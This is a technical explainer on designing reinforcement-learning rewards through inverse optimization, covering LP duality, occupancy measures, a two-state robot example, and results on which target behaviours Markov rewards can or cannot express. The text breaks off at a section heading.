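# Designing rewards with inverse optimization: how to make a desired behaviour optimal

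## The problem and the mathematics it needs

Inverse optimization is a branch of operations research, the applied mathematics of planning and decision-making. In ordinary optimization, we start with an objective and constraints and compute the best decision. In inverse optimization, we start with a decision and compute an objective, or sometimes constraints, that would make it the best. In their survey *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) call these the forward problem and the inverse problem.

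The idea applies directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward supplied by its designer. Choosing that reward is hard. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, give the example of driving, where the designer must decide how much to reward the agent for arriving quickly, safely and cheaply. A designer who gets the balance wrong may get behaviour that nobody intended. But often the designer can say what the agent should do, even without knowing which reward would produce that behaviour. The designer can then treat the agent as a solver of a forward problem and compute a reward for which the desired behaviour is the solution.

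### Setting road costs to fit a route

In a simple example, four one-way roads connect towns A, B, C and D. The road from A to B costs a driver 2, and the road from B to D costs 2. The road from A to C costs 3, and the road from C to D costs 4. The forward problem is to get the driver from A to D at the lowest total cost. Going through B costs 4 and going through C costs 7, so the driver goes through B.

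Suppose a planner wants the driver to go through C. The inverse problem is to find road costs that make this route the cheapest. Any costs work if the two roads through C cost no more in total than the two through B. The route through C currently costs 3 more, so the planner could add a toll of 3 to the road from B to D, cut the cost of the road from C to D by 3, or spread the change over all four roads. Setting every cost to zero also works, but only because all routes then cost the same.

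In general notation, the forward problem is to minimise f(x, θ) over the allowed decisions x, where θ stands for the parameters of the objective (here the road costs). For a desired decision x̂, the inverse-feasible set contains every θ for which x̂ is among the best decisions. That set usually has many members, so the inverse problem needs a second criterion h(θ) to choose between them. The most common choice in the literature, according to Chan and colleagues, is the distance from a θ the modeller already has.

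Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, set up the road problem this way. They started from a network with given costs and a list of routes, and looked for the smallest change to the costs, in the least-squares sense, that made each listed route a shortest one. They also pointed out the main obstacle, which is that the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A route is shortest if it costs no more than each of its rivals, so each rival adds a constraint. With four towns there is one rival, but on a square street grid ten blocks by ten there are 184,756 routes between opposite corners that never double back.

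### Linear programs and duality

Linear programming avoids this obstacle. A linear program is an optimization problem whose objective is a weighted sum of the unknowns and whose constraints are equations or inequalities between such sums. The driver's problem is a linear program in which the unknowns are the amounts of traffic on each road. One unit of traffic leaves A, one unit arrives at D, and at every other town the traffic coming in equals the traffic going out. The objective is the sum, over all roads, of traffic times cost. The allowed solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and because the objective is linear, at least one of its corners is a best solution.

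Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program built from the same numbers. In the road example, the dual's unknowns are labels, one for each town. A has the label 0, and along any road the label may rise by at most the cost of that road. The dual problem is to make D's label as large as possible. The labels 0, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D satisfy these constraints. The rises along any route from A to D add up to 4, and no rise exceeds the cost of its road, so every route costs at least 4. The route through B costs exactly 4, so it is optimal, and the proof doesn't require comparing it with any other route.

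This works for linear programs in general. Any allowed solution of the dual gives a bound on what the original problem can achieve, and if the original has a best solution, the best bound equals the best value. This equality is called strong duality. For roads, it means that a route is cheapest exactly when some allowed labelling rises along each road on the route by that road's full cost. Testing this takes one inequality per road, however many routes there are.

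The test also shows the planner what to change. Under the labels above, the road from C to D costs 4 but the label rises by only 1, which leaves a slack of 3. If the planner cuts the cost to 1, the label rises by the full cost on both roads of the route through C, so that route becomes a cheapest one. In general, the planner solves the ordinary shortest-path problem once, then takes each road that is on the wanted route but not on the current cheapest one and lowers its cost by its slack. The other roads stay the same. Ahuja and Orlin (2001) prove in *Inverse Optimization* that this method always gives the smallest total change. The wanted route then ties with the old one, so a planner who needs drivers to use it may want to make it strictly cheaper.

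Their more general theorem matters more for reward design. If the forward problem is a linear program, and we measure the change in the objective by either the total change across its coefficients or the largest change to any one coefficient, then the inverse problem is also a linear program, so it is about as tractable as the forward problem.

### Designing and estimating

People solve inverse problems either to discover the true values of unknown parameters or to choose values that make a desired solution optimal. A road authority that sets tolls is doing the second, since there is no true toll to discover. Drivers who each pick the best route for themselves can produce a flow that wastes everybody's time, and Ahuja and Orlin describe how tolls can make the drivers' selfish flow coincide with the efficient one. The authority may minimize either the total of the tolls or the largest single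 toll. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case involving hazardous cargo. The authority first computes the routes with the least risk to the public, ignoring what the carrier would pay. It then solves an inverse problem to find the smallest total toll that makes those routes the carrier's cheapest.

A seismologist, by contrast, is estimating. In Burton and Toint's second application, the network is a block of ground divided into cells, and the cost of an arc is the time a seismic wave takes to pass from one cell to the next. Instruments record when the waves from an earthquake arrive. If the waves take the quickest path, their arrival times carry information about the cells. Only one set of transmission times is correct, even if others fit the arrivals equally well. Burton and Toint's traffic example resembles toll setting, but it is also an estimation problem, because the planners want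 to learn the route costs that drivers perceive and use the routes drivers take to correct the official figures.

Design and estimation use the same constraints but have different standards of success. A designer can choose any member of the inverse-feasible set, based on price, simplicity or safety. For estimation, a large set is a problem because all but one of its members are wrong. The two uses also tend to need different formulations. Chan and colleagues associate design with exact optimality, because the designer picks the target, and estimation with formulations that tolerate misfit, because measurements are noisy and people are inconsistent.

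Inverse optimization can be used to design a reward for an agent. The corresponding estimation problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent is pursuing it.

The designer's freedom comes with the assumption that the designer knows how the agent makes decisions. For tolls, this means knowing what drivers pay to use each road. For a reward, it means knowing where the agent's actions lead and trusting the agent to find the best behaviour under whatever reward it receives. An agent that learns badly can fail to learn the desired behaviour even when the reward is computed perfectly.

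### Two literatures

Geophysicists studied inverse problems first, and Ahuja and Orlin credit Burton and Toint with bringing the subject into mathematical programming. Burton and Toint knew of no earlier method built for inverse shortest paths. The other line of work began in machine learning. According to Junca and Leiva, Stuart Russell informally proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. Ng and Russell then supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They described the set of all rewards that make a given behaviour optimal and found that it is large, a difficulty they called degeneracy. To choose from this set, they looked for the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives, which again led to a linear program.

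Ahuja and Orlin's general treatment appeared the following year, so a group in computer science and another in operations research had applied linear programming to closely related questions at almost the same time. Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* cites both of Burton and Toint's papers on the subject but nothing on IRL. This is only weak evidence that the two fields were separate, because Ng and Russell's paper was so new. Stronger evidence came twenty years later, when Chan and colleagues judged that the fields had developed in parallel "with limited cross-pollination", even though researchers had by then formulated the inverse problem for sequential decisions in the terms of operations research. Chan and colleagues also noted that newer IRL methods draw more on maximum likelihood and gradient descent than on optimality conditions.

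The separation has narrowed somewhat since. Junca and Leiva still called the connection "relatively underexplored" in 2025, but their own method starts from it. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists IRL as an application of inverse optimization, with Ng and Russell as the representative source. The two fields still use different vocabulary. For example, operations researchers use the term "inverse-feasible set" for what IRL researchers call the "feasible reward set".

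### Sequential choice as a linear program

An agent makes a series of choices, often without being sure where each one will lead. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′|s,a) of arriving next in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Taking that action earns a reward r(s,a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward h steps ahead is multiplied by γ^h. The distribution μ0 gives the probability of starting in each state.

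A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(a|s) the probability of choosing a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of the rewards from that state onwards. The best attainable values v satisfy the Bellman equations,

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. In words, the best one can do from here is the best combination of the reward now and the discounted value of wherever one lands.

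None of this looks linear yet. A policy's choices compound over time, and its total reward is a complicated function of the probabilities π(a|s). A change of variables removes the complication. In place of the policy, use the discounted frequency with which the agent takes each action in each state. This is the occupancy measure, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define as

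d(s,a) = (1−γ) × the expected sum over steps h of γ^h, counting only the steps at which the agent is in s and takes a.

The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to one. We write **d** for the list of entries and r for the list of rewards. The policy's expected discounted reward, scaled by the same factor, is then r·**d**, the sum of each reward times the frequency with which the agent collects it. This sum is linear in **d**.

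What remains is to say which lists **d** some policy can produce. The answer is a balance rule much like the one for traffic. The weight on a state must equal the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that flows in from other states and from the state itself:

Σ d(s′,a) over actions a = (1−γ) μ0(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) d(s,a) over all pairs (s,a).

There is one such equation for each state s′. Kim and colleagues collect them in a matrix M with a row for each state and a column for each state-action pair. Its entry in row s′ and column (s,a) is −γP(s′|s,a), plus 1 if s′ and s are the same state. The agent's forward problem becomes

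maximise r·**d** subject to M**d** = (1−γ)μ0, **d** ≥ 0.

Junca and Leiva cite the textbook theorem that every policy yields a solution of these constraints and every solution comes from a policy. Dividing each d(s,a) by the total weight on s recovers the policy, except in states the agent never visits, where the total is zero. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that, for processes that stop after a fixed number of steps, any action will do in an unvisited state because it cannot alter the occupancy measure. Junca and Leiva avoid the problem by giving every state a positive chance of being the starting state. Without this assumption, a designer who states the target as an occupancy measure leaves open what the agent does in states the target behaviour never visits.

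The dual of this program has one unknown per state:

minimise (1−γ) μ0·v subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The optimal values from the Bellman equations solve it. Like the town labels on the road map, they bound what any policy can earn, and a policy reaches the bound if it uses only actions for which the inequality is an equality. The reward enters these inequalities linearly, so they remain linear in the inverse problem, where the values and the reward are both unknown.

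### A two-state example

The smallest interesting case has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, stay and move. Both actions are deterministic: stay keeps the agent where it is and move takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Four numbers make up the reward:

| | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a = r(s1,stay) | b = r(s1,move) |
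| s2 | c = r(s2,stay) | d = r(s2,move) |

The plain letter d is this single reward, and the bold **d** is the occupancy measure. The existing reward is (a, b, c, d) = (3, 0, 2, 0). For example, a robot could earn 3 per step for standing in a doorway, s1, and 2 per step for standing in its dock, s2.

Under this reward the agent stays where it is. Staying in s1 forever earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and staying in s2 forever earns 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. These are the best attainable values, because moving once and then staying earns less from either state. Moving from s1 earns nothing now and half of 4 afterwards, a total of 2. Moving from s2 earns nothing now and half of 6 afterwards, a total of 3.

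The linear program gives the same answer. Its two balance equations are

0.5 d(s1,stay) + d(s1,move) − 0.5 d(s2,move) = 0.25
0.5 d(s2,stay) + d(s2,move) − 0.5 d(s1,move) = 0.25

With four unknowns and two equations, the allowed occupancy measures form a flat four-sided figure. Its corners are the four policies that involve no randomness:

| In s1 | In s2 | d(s1,stay) | d(s1,move) | d(s2,stay) | d(s2,move) | r·**d** |
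|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| stay | move | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| move | stay | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| move | move | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Policies that randomize their actions fill the rest of the figure. The largest entry in the last column is 2.5, for the policy that stays in both states. It equals 1−γ times the average of the two values 6 and 4, as strong duality requires.

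The designer instead wants the robot to leave the doorway and remain in its dock, so the target policy is to move from s1 and stay in s2. Under the existing reward, this policy is worth 4 from s2, as before, but only 2 from s1, where staying is worth 6. Its overall return is 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the current optimal policy. The designer can change only the four numbers a, b, c and d, not where the actions lead or how the agent discounts the future.

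## Stating the desired behaviour and checking that a reward can produce it

The robot's target, to move from s1 and stay in s2, fixes one action in every state. A designer may want to fix less, for example by forbidding one dangerous action and leaving the rest open, or more, by ranking the behaviours the robot could settle into if it never finds the best one. Some of these targets have no reward that produces them, and it is better to find that out before trying to choose one. The limits arise because rewards in an MDP are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

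### One policy, or part of one

The easiest target is a single deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The designer sets the reward to 0 for the target action in each state and −1 for any other action. The target policy then receives 0 at every step, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it visits has a lower return. For the robot, this reward is (a, b, c, d) = (−1, 0, 0, −1). The target has a return of 0, compared with −0.5 for staying in both states, −0.5 for moving in both, and −1 for staying in s1 and moving from s2. Skalse and Abate (2024) use the same construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* and call this case "rather trivial".

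Skalse and Abate point out that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Randomizing equally is optimal only if all three actions have the same expected reward, and then always playing rock is also optimal. So a designer who wants an unpredictable agent can at most use the reward to make it indifferent between the actions.

Often the designer only cares about some of the actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the designer lists the admissible actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only listed actions in the states it visits. The reward must make every optimal policy admissible, but it doesn't have to make every admissible policy optimal. The designer can easily find such a reward by picking any admissible policy and using the 0 and −1 construction.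 However, finding the smallest change to an existing reward that meets this requirement is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Sets and orderings

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that naming the best policy can leave out too much. They give the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. They therefore study three richer kinds of target:

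| Target | What the reward must do |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Give all of them the same return, and every other deterministic policy a lower one |
| An ordering of policies | Give the policies returns that agree with every comparison in the ordering |
| An ordering of trajectories | Do the same for sequences of N states and actions, using the discounted reward along each sequence |

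The orderings can be partial, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked. An ordering of trajectories can express, for example, that the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty.

Skalse and Abate also prefer orderings, because in a complex environment the agent will probably not find the optimal policy, so the reward should rank the imperfect policies correctly too. This is a much stronger requirement than making one policy optimal, and Abel and colleagues prove that it cannot always be met. For each of the three kinds of target, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

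### An impossible target

The proof uses an environment with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, 1 and 2, in which the action doesn't affect the next state. Let π12 be the policy that takes action 1 in s1 and action 2 in s2, and define π11, π21 and π22 in the same way. The designer accepts only π12 and π21, so the agent should use each action in exactly one state.

Because the actions don't affect the transitions, every policy spends the same discounted time w1 in s1 and w2 in s2. The value of a policy is therefore

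V(πij) = w1 r(s1,i) + w2 r(s2,j).

If we add the values of π11 and π22, each of the four rewards appears once with its weight. The same happens if we add the values of π12 and π21, so

V(π11) + V(π22) = V(π12) + V(π21).

Suppose π12 and π21 both have the best attainable value, V*. The right side is 2V*, so the left side is too. Neither π11 nor π22 can have a value above V*, so both have value V*, and all four policies are optimal. The reward can't make action 2 better in s2 only when the agent uses action 1 in s1.

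The robot's actions do affect where it goes, but the equivalent target is still impossible. The policies that stay in exactly one state are opposite corners of the four-sided figure of occupancy measures. The figure's two diagonals cross, and working out where they cross gives an equation that holds for every reward:

0.75 V(stay, stay) + 0.25 V(move, move) = 0.5 V(stay, move) + 0.5 V(move, stay).

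Here V is the scaled return r·**d**, and each bracket gives the action in s1 and then in s2. Under the existing reward, both sides equal 1.875. If both policies on the right are optimal, both on the left must be too. Abel and colleagues state that the task is impossible whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor, so changing those along with the reward wouldn't help.

Skalse and Abate give a test for whether some reward makes exactly a given set of policies optimal. A set passes if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of allowed actions for each state. The 0 and −1 construction then gives the reward. No other set passes, because all optimal policies agree on the long-run value of each action in each state, so an agent can switch between them from state to state without losing value. The test is exact when every state can be a starting state, as in the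 robot example.

In DeepMind's announcement of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a more natural task that no reward can produce if the state is only the agent's position. The agent must go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position doesn't show. The designer can fix this by adding the direction of travel to the state. The task can then be written as a list of allowed actions for each state, with both directions allowed at the start and only the current direction afterwards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to detect when the description of the state is too poor for the task.

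### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Those algorithms are linear programs. For a set of acceptable policies, the unknowns are the rewards, one for each state-action pair. The designer first computes the occupancy measure **d** of each acceptable policy. A policy's return is r·**d**, which is linear in the rewards, so requiring all the acceptable policies to have the same return gives linear equations. Requiring them to beat another policy by at least ε gives a linear inequality. The program then maximizes ε, with the rewards kept between fixed limits because otherwise doubling them all would double ε. A reward that meets the target exists only if the largest ε is positive, in which case the solution is one.

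Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy is difficult because there are so many. With twenty states and four actions, there are 4^20 deterministic policies, more than a trillion. Abel and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by using only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, which they call the fringe. In this example, only 60 policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

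Checking the fringe is enough because of a standard result about MDPs that we can make any policy optimal by changing the action in one state at a time, without the policy ever getting worse. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy, but no acceptable policy is optimal. If we improved an acceptable policy in this way until it was optimal, some step would take us from an acceptable policy to a fringe policy. That step would make the policy worse, which is a contradiction, so some acceptable policy must be optimal.

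Any unacceptable policy can be improved step by step towards that optimum. Just before the path enters the acceptable set, it passes through the fringe. The starting policy is no better than this fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy. So every acceptable policy is better than every unacceptable one, including those the program never examined. For the robot's target, the fringe contains only the policy that stays in both states and the policy that moves in both, so the program never has to compare the target with the opposite corner of the figure.

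Abel and colleagues say that the fringe has at most |A| policies for each acceptable one, where |A| is the number of actions. This seems to overlook the choice of which state to change. The correct limit is |S|(|A|−1), where |S| is the number of states. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only as a power of the input size, but the input includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous. If the designer fixes the action in one of the twenty states and accepts anything elsewhere, there are about 275 billion acceptable policies. Listing the allowed actions for each state is a much better way to state that target.

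The programs for orderings are simpler, since each comparison between two policies or two trajectories is already a linear inequality in the rewards.

### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how often a reward can achieve a random set of acceptable policies, drawing 200 sets for each setting. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set had two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were not achievable with any reward. The achievable share fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies within a set became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

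Skalse and Abate's test lets us calculate exactly, in some cases, what share of policy sets a reward can make optimal while making all other policies worse. If there are four states and three actions, and the agent visits every state whatever it does, there are 81 deterministic policies. A reward can make two of them optimal and the rest worse only if the two differ in a single state. Each policy differs in a single state from 8 of the other 80, so a reward can do this for one in ten pairs. For sets of any size, there are 7 ways to allow at least one of the three actions in each state, so a reward can do this for 7^4 = 2,401 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^24 sets of policies.

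These numbers understate the promise of reward design. A random collection of policies is unlikely to resemble anything a designer would want, and requiring every acceptable policy to be optimal is a strict standard. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent has solved the task once it finds one acceptable policy. A designer who is satisfied with that can pick one policy from the set and make it optimal. The impossibility matters when the designer needs the reward to let the agent choose among all the acceptable policies, or to rank imperfect ones.

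Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent learns well from a computed reward. They used the grid with the goal and the fire, and made the agent slip sideways on 35% of its moves. The target was a pair of very cautious policies, which take a safe sideways action next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, it quickly learned one of the two policies under the computed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from the target. The test favours the computed reward, because Abel and colleagues built that reward from the same policies they used for scoring.

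### Looser standards and several rewards

A designer can relax the requirement that all acceptable policies have equal returns. Under what Abel and colleagues call the range criterion, the returns may differ as long as every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose that only π22 is unacceptable in the environment where actions don't affect transitions. No reward can make the other three policies equally good and π22 worse, because if three of the values in the equation are V*, the fourth is too. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 meets the range criterion, because π11 then has the highest return, π12 and π21 come next, and π22 comes last.

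For the robot, there are 15 possible sets of acceptable deterministic policies. For nine of them, a reward can make all the policies in the set equally good and better than the rest. The range criterion also allows the four sets of three policies. The remaining two sets, the pairs of opposite corners, fail under either criterion because the weighted average of one pair always equals that of the other. A drawback of the range criterion is that an agent that maximises its reward will pursue the best of the acceptable policies, so the others matter only if it falls short.

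Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, explains the range criterion geometrically. Each policy is a point given by its occupancy measure, and a reward with a minimum acceptable return defines a flat boundary through the space of these points. Such a boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if the smallest convex shapes around the two groups don't touch. When the acceptable policies are at opposite corners of the robot's figure, these shapes are the two diagonals, which cross, so no boundary can separate the groups.

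Miura then allows several rewards at once, each with its own minimum, and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all of them. Suitable rewards exist if no unacceptable policy lies inside the convex shape around the acceptable ones. Deterministic policies are corners of the figure, so they always meet this condition unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. It takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy. For the robot, two rewards are enough to pick out the policies that stay in exactly one state. One gives 1 for every move and the other gives −1. On the first reward, always moving scores 1, always staying scores 0, and the two acceptable policies each score 0.25. A minimum of 0.1 on the first reward rules out always staying, and a minimum of −0.5 on the second rules out always moving, so only the two acceptable policies remain.

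Miura's result covers only the policies that the designer has listed. An unlisted policy that moves the robot with probability 0.3 in each state would also meet both minimums. The solution also requires an agent that can satisfy several constraints, which is a different forward problem from maximising one reward.

Skalse and Abate show that a designer can replace several rewards with a single one that ranks all policies in the same way only if the rule for combining the rewards amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising whichever score is lowest, and maximising one score once another reaches a minimum. A single reward can still make the best policy under one of these rules optimal, without reproducing the whole ranking, if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

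*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises a more general result from 2023 by Bowling and colleagues. If the discount can vary with the agent's experience, a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four expected utility axioms and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Miura suggests that the impossible targets violate one of the four, the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two options should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. In the environment where actions don't affect transitions, an equal mixture of π12 and π21 has the same occupancy measure as an equal mixture of π11 and π22. A designer who likes the first pair and dislikes the second would therefore have to both like and dislike the same behaviour.

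### When the designer can't set every reward

So far the designer could choose a separate reward for each state-action pair. In practice there may be less freedom. The robot's designer might have only a position sensor, so that the reward depends on the state alone, with r1 for being in s1 and r2 for being in s2. The four returns are then:

| In s1 | In s2 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0.5 r1 + 0.5 r2 |
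| stay | move | 0.75 r1 + 0.25 r2 |
| move | stay | 0.25 r1 + 0.75 r2 |
| move | move | 0.5 r1 + 0.5 r2 |

Moving in both states is at least as good as the second policy only if r2 ≥ r1, and at least as good as the third only if r1 ≥ r2. So it is optimal only when r1 = r2, and then every policy ties. With the full set of rewards, the designer could have made it the only optimal policy by rewarding moves. The designer's actual target, moving from s1 and staying in s2, is still achievable, because it is the only optimal policy whenever r2 > r1.

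If rewards can depend only on the state, there may also be no single reward that works in two environments. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent should take action 1 in s1 and action 2 in s2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 switches its state. In the second, these effects are reversed. The target behaviour therefore ends with the agent staying in s1 in the first environment and in s2 in the second. A state reward would have to be higher for s1 in the first environment and higher for s2 in the second. If the reward could depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the target actions and −1 for the others would work in both.

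Checking whether a reward can produce the desired behaviour is difficult when rewards are restricted to a few fixed values. Abel and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the next state and must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. Their linear programs are efficient because they allow rewards to take any numerical value.

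In large problems, designers often build the reward from features, which are numbers that describe each state and action. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a feasibility test for linear MDPs, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. The paper studies attacks that alter an agent's rewards to make it follow a target policy, but the designer's problem is similar. The test computes feature weights that maximise a gap ε. In every state the target policy visits, the long-run value of the target action must exceed that of any other action by at least ε. The weights must also stay within a size limit and leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged. An attack with low total cost can achieve the target only if the largest gap is greater than zero.

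A designer who can change the rewards for the target actions could drop that last condition, so some targets that fail the attacker's test may still be achievable for the designer. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also extend the test to sets of target policies, provided that each set consists of all combinations of the actions allowed in each state and its policies visit the same states. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to test them one at a time. Otherwise an agent could start by following one policy and reach a state where only another policy's rewards would have guided it correctly.

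## Writing optimality as constraints on the reward

A decision is optimal if no other allowed decision does better. If the forward problem is to minimise f(x, θ), the parameters θ make the decision x̂ optimal when

f(x̂, θ) ≤ f(x, θ) for every allowed x.

For the robot, we can write out every comparison. The target is to move from s1 and stay in s2, which has a return of 0.25b + 0.75c. There are three other deterministic policies:

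| Alternative | Its return | The target is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|
| stay in both states | 0.5a + 0.5c | 2a ≤ b + c |
| move in both states | 0.5b + 0.5d | 2d ≤ 3c − b |
| stay in s1, move from s2 | 0.75a + 0.25d | 3a + d ≤ b + 3c |

Randomized policies add no conditions, because their returns are weighted averages of the returns of deterministic policies. The condition 3a + d ≤ b + 3c is also redundant, because it is the sum of 1.5 times 2a ≤ b + c and half of 2d ≤ 3c − b. So these last two inequalities describe every reward that makes the target optimal.

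Writing out every comparison is impractical in larger problems. A continuous problem has infinitely many allowed decisions, and Chan and colleagues explain that early work therefore concentrated on network and integer problems, where the list can be finite. A finite list can still be too long to write out, as with the routes through a street grid. Comparing the target only with the policies in its fringe makes the list much shorter, but the designer still has to compute an occupancy measure for each one. Duality gives equivalent conditions that don't require computing any of the alternatives.

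### Linear problems

Take a linear forward problem in the form

minimise θ·x subject to Gx = q, x ≥ 0.

Here θ lists the costs, and the matrix G and the list q describe the constraints. In the road problem, x_i is the traffic on road i, and each row of Gx = q balances the traffic at one town. The dual problem is

maximise q·y subject to G_i·y ≤ θ_i for every i,

where G_i is column i of G. For roads, y lists the town labels, and G_i·y is the rise in the label along road i.

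Suppose x̂ satisfies the constraints of the forward problem and y satisfies those of the dual. Since Gx̂ = q, the difference between the cost of x̂ and the dual bound is

θ·x̂ − q·y = Σ x̂_i (θ_i − G_i·y).

Each term on the right is x̂_i times the slack in one dual constraint, and neither factor can be negative. By strong duality, x̂ is optimal exactly when some allowed y makes the left side zero. A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so x̂ is optimal exactly when, for some allowed y, the slack is zero wherever x̂_i is positive. This condition is called complementary slackness, and the equation shows that it is equivalent to strong duality.

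In the inverse problem, x̂ is known, while θ and y are unknown. Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, use complementary slackness to write the constraints as

G_i·y = θ_i wherever x̂_i > 0,
G_i·y ≤ θ_i wherever x̂_i = 0.

These conditions are jointly linear in θ and y, with one for each variable in the forward problem. With strong duality, we would instead write the inequality for every i and add the single equation θ·x̂ = q·y. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice starts to matter when the target only has to be approximately optimal, because the two formulations suggest different measures of error.

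We can check the conditions on the route through C. With A's label at 0, the equalities set C's label to θ_AC and D's label to θ_AC + θ_CD. The inequalities require B's label to be at most θ_AB and at least θ_AC + θ_CD − θ_BD. A suitable label for B exists exactly when

θ_AC + θ_CD ≤ θ_AB + θ_BD,

which is the planner's original condition that the route through C costs no more than the route through B.

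Elhedhli and Okur note that x̂ should lie on the boundary of the allowed set for the results to be meaningful. If every x̂_i is positive, all the conditions are equalities, so every allowed decision has the same cost, q·y. For example, a planner who wants one driver to choose at random between the two routes must make them cost the same.

### Convex problems

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend complementary slackness to problems with curved objectives and constraints. Suppose the agent minimises a convex function f(x, θ) subject to constraints g_j(x) ≤ 0, where each g_j is also convex. If at least one decision satisfies all the constraints strictly, x̂ is optimal exactly when there are multipliers λ_j ≥ 0 such that

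∇f(x̂, θ) + Σ λ_j ∇g_j(x̂) = 0, and λ_j g_j(x̂) = 0 for every j.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each component of x. The second condition allows a multiplier to be positive only if x̂ is at the limit of its constraint. The first condition then means that any small step that lowers f at a steady rate would break one of those constraints.

*Inverse conic programming with applications* (Iyengar and Kang, 2005) uses the KKT conditions to turn the inverse problem into an ordinary optimization problem. As Chan and colleagues state it, the result applies when θ appears only in the objective. Because x̂ is known, each g_j(x̂) and its gradient are constants, so the conditions are linear in the multipliers. If ∇f(x̂, θ) is also affine in θ (linear plus a constant), finding the suitable θ closest to an existing one is a convex problem.

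Many common objectives meet this requirement. One is a weighted sum of fixed convex functions, where θ lists the weights. Chan and colleagues report that its inverse problem is a linear program if the forward problem has only known linear equality constraints. Another is a quadratic objective with unknown coefficients. Its inverse problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem in which an unknown matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

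For example, suppose an agent sets a heater to a level x between 0 and 1 to minimise (x − θ)², where the designer chooses θ. At the target level x̂, the slope is 2(x̂ − θ), which is affine in θ. If the target is 0.4, it lies between the limits, so the slope must be zero and θ must be 0.4. If the target is 1, any θ of at least 1 works, because the upper limit stops the agent from going further. But if the designer also chooses a weight w, and the agent minimises w(x − θ)², the slope contains the product wθ and is no longer affine in the unknowns.

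Reward design needs the convex version if the agent maximises something other than r·**d**. For example, the objective might also include a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and that of some reference behaviour. The reward still enters the gradient linearly, so the inverse problem remains convex.

### When the inverse problem is harder

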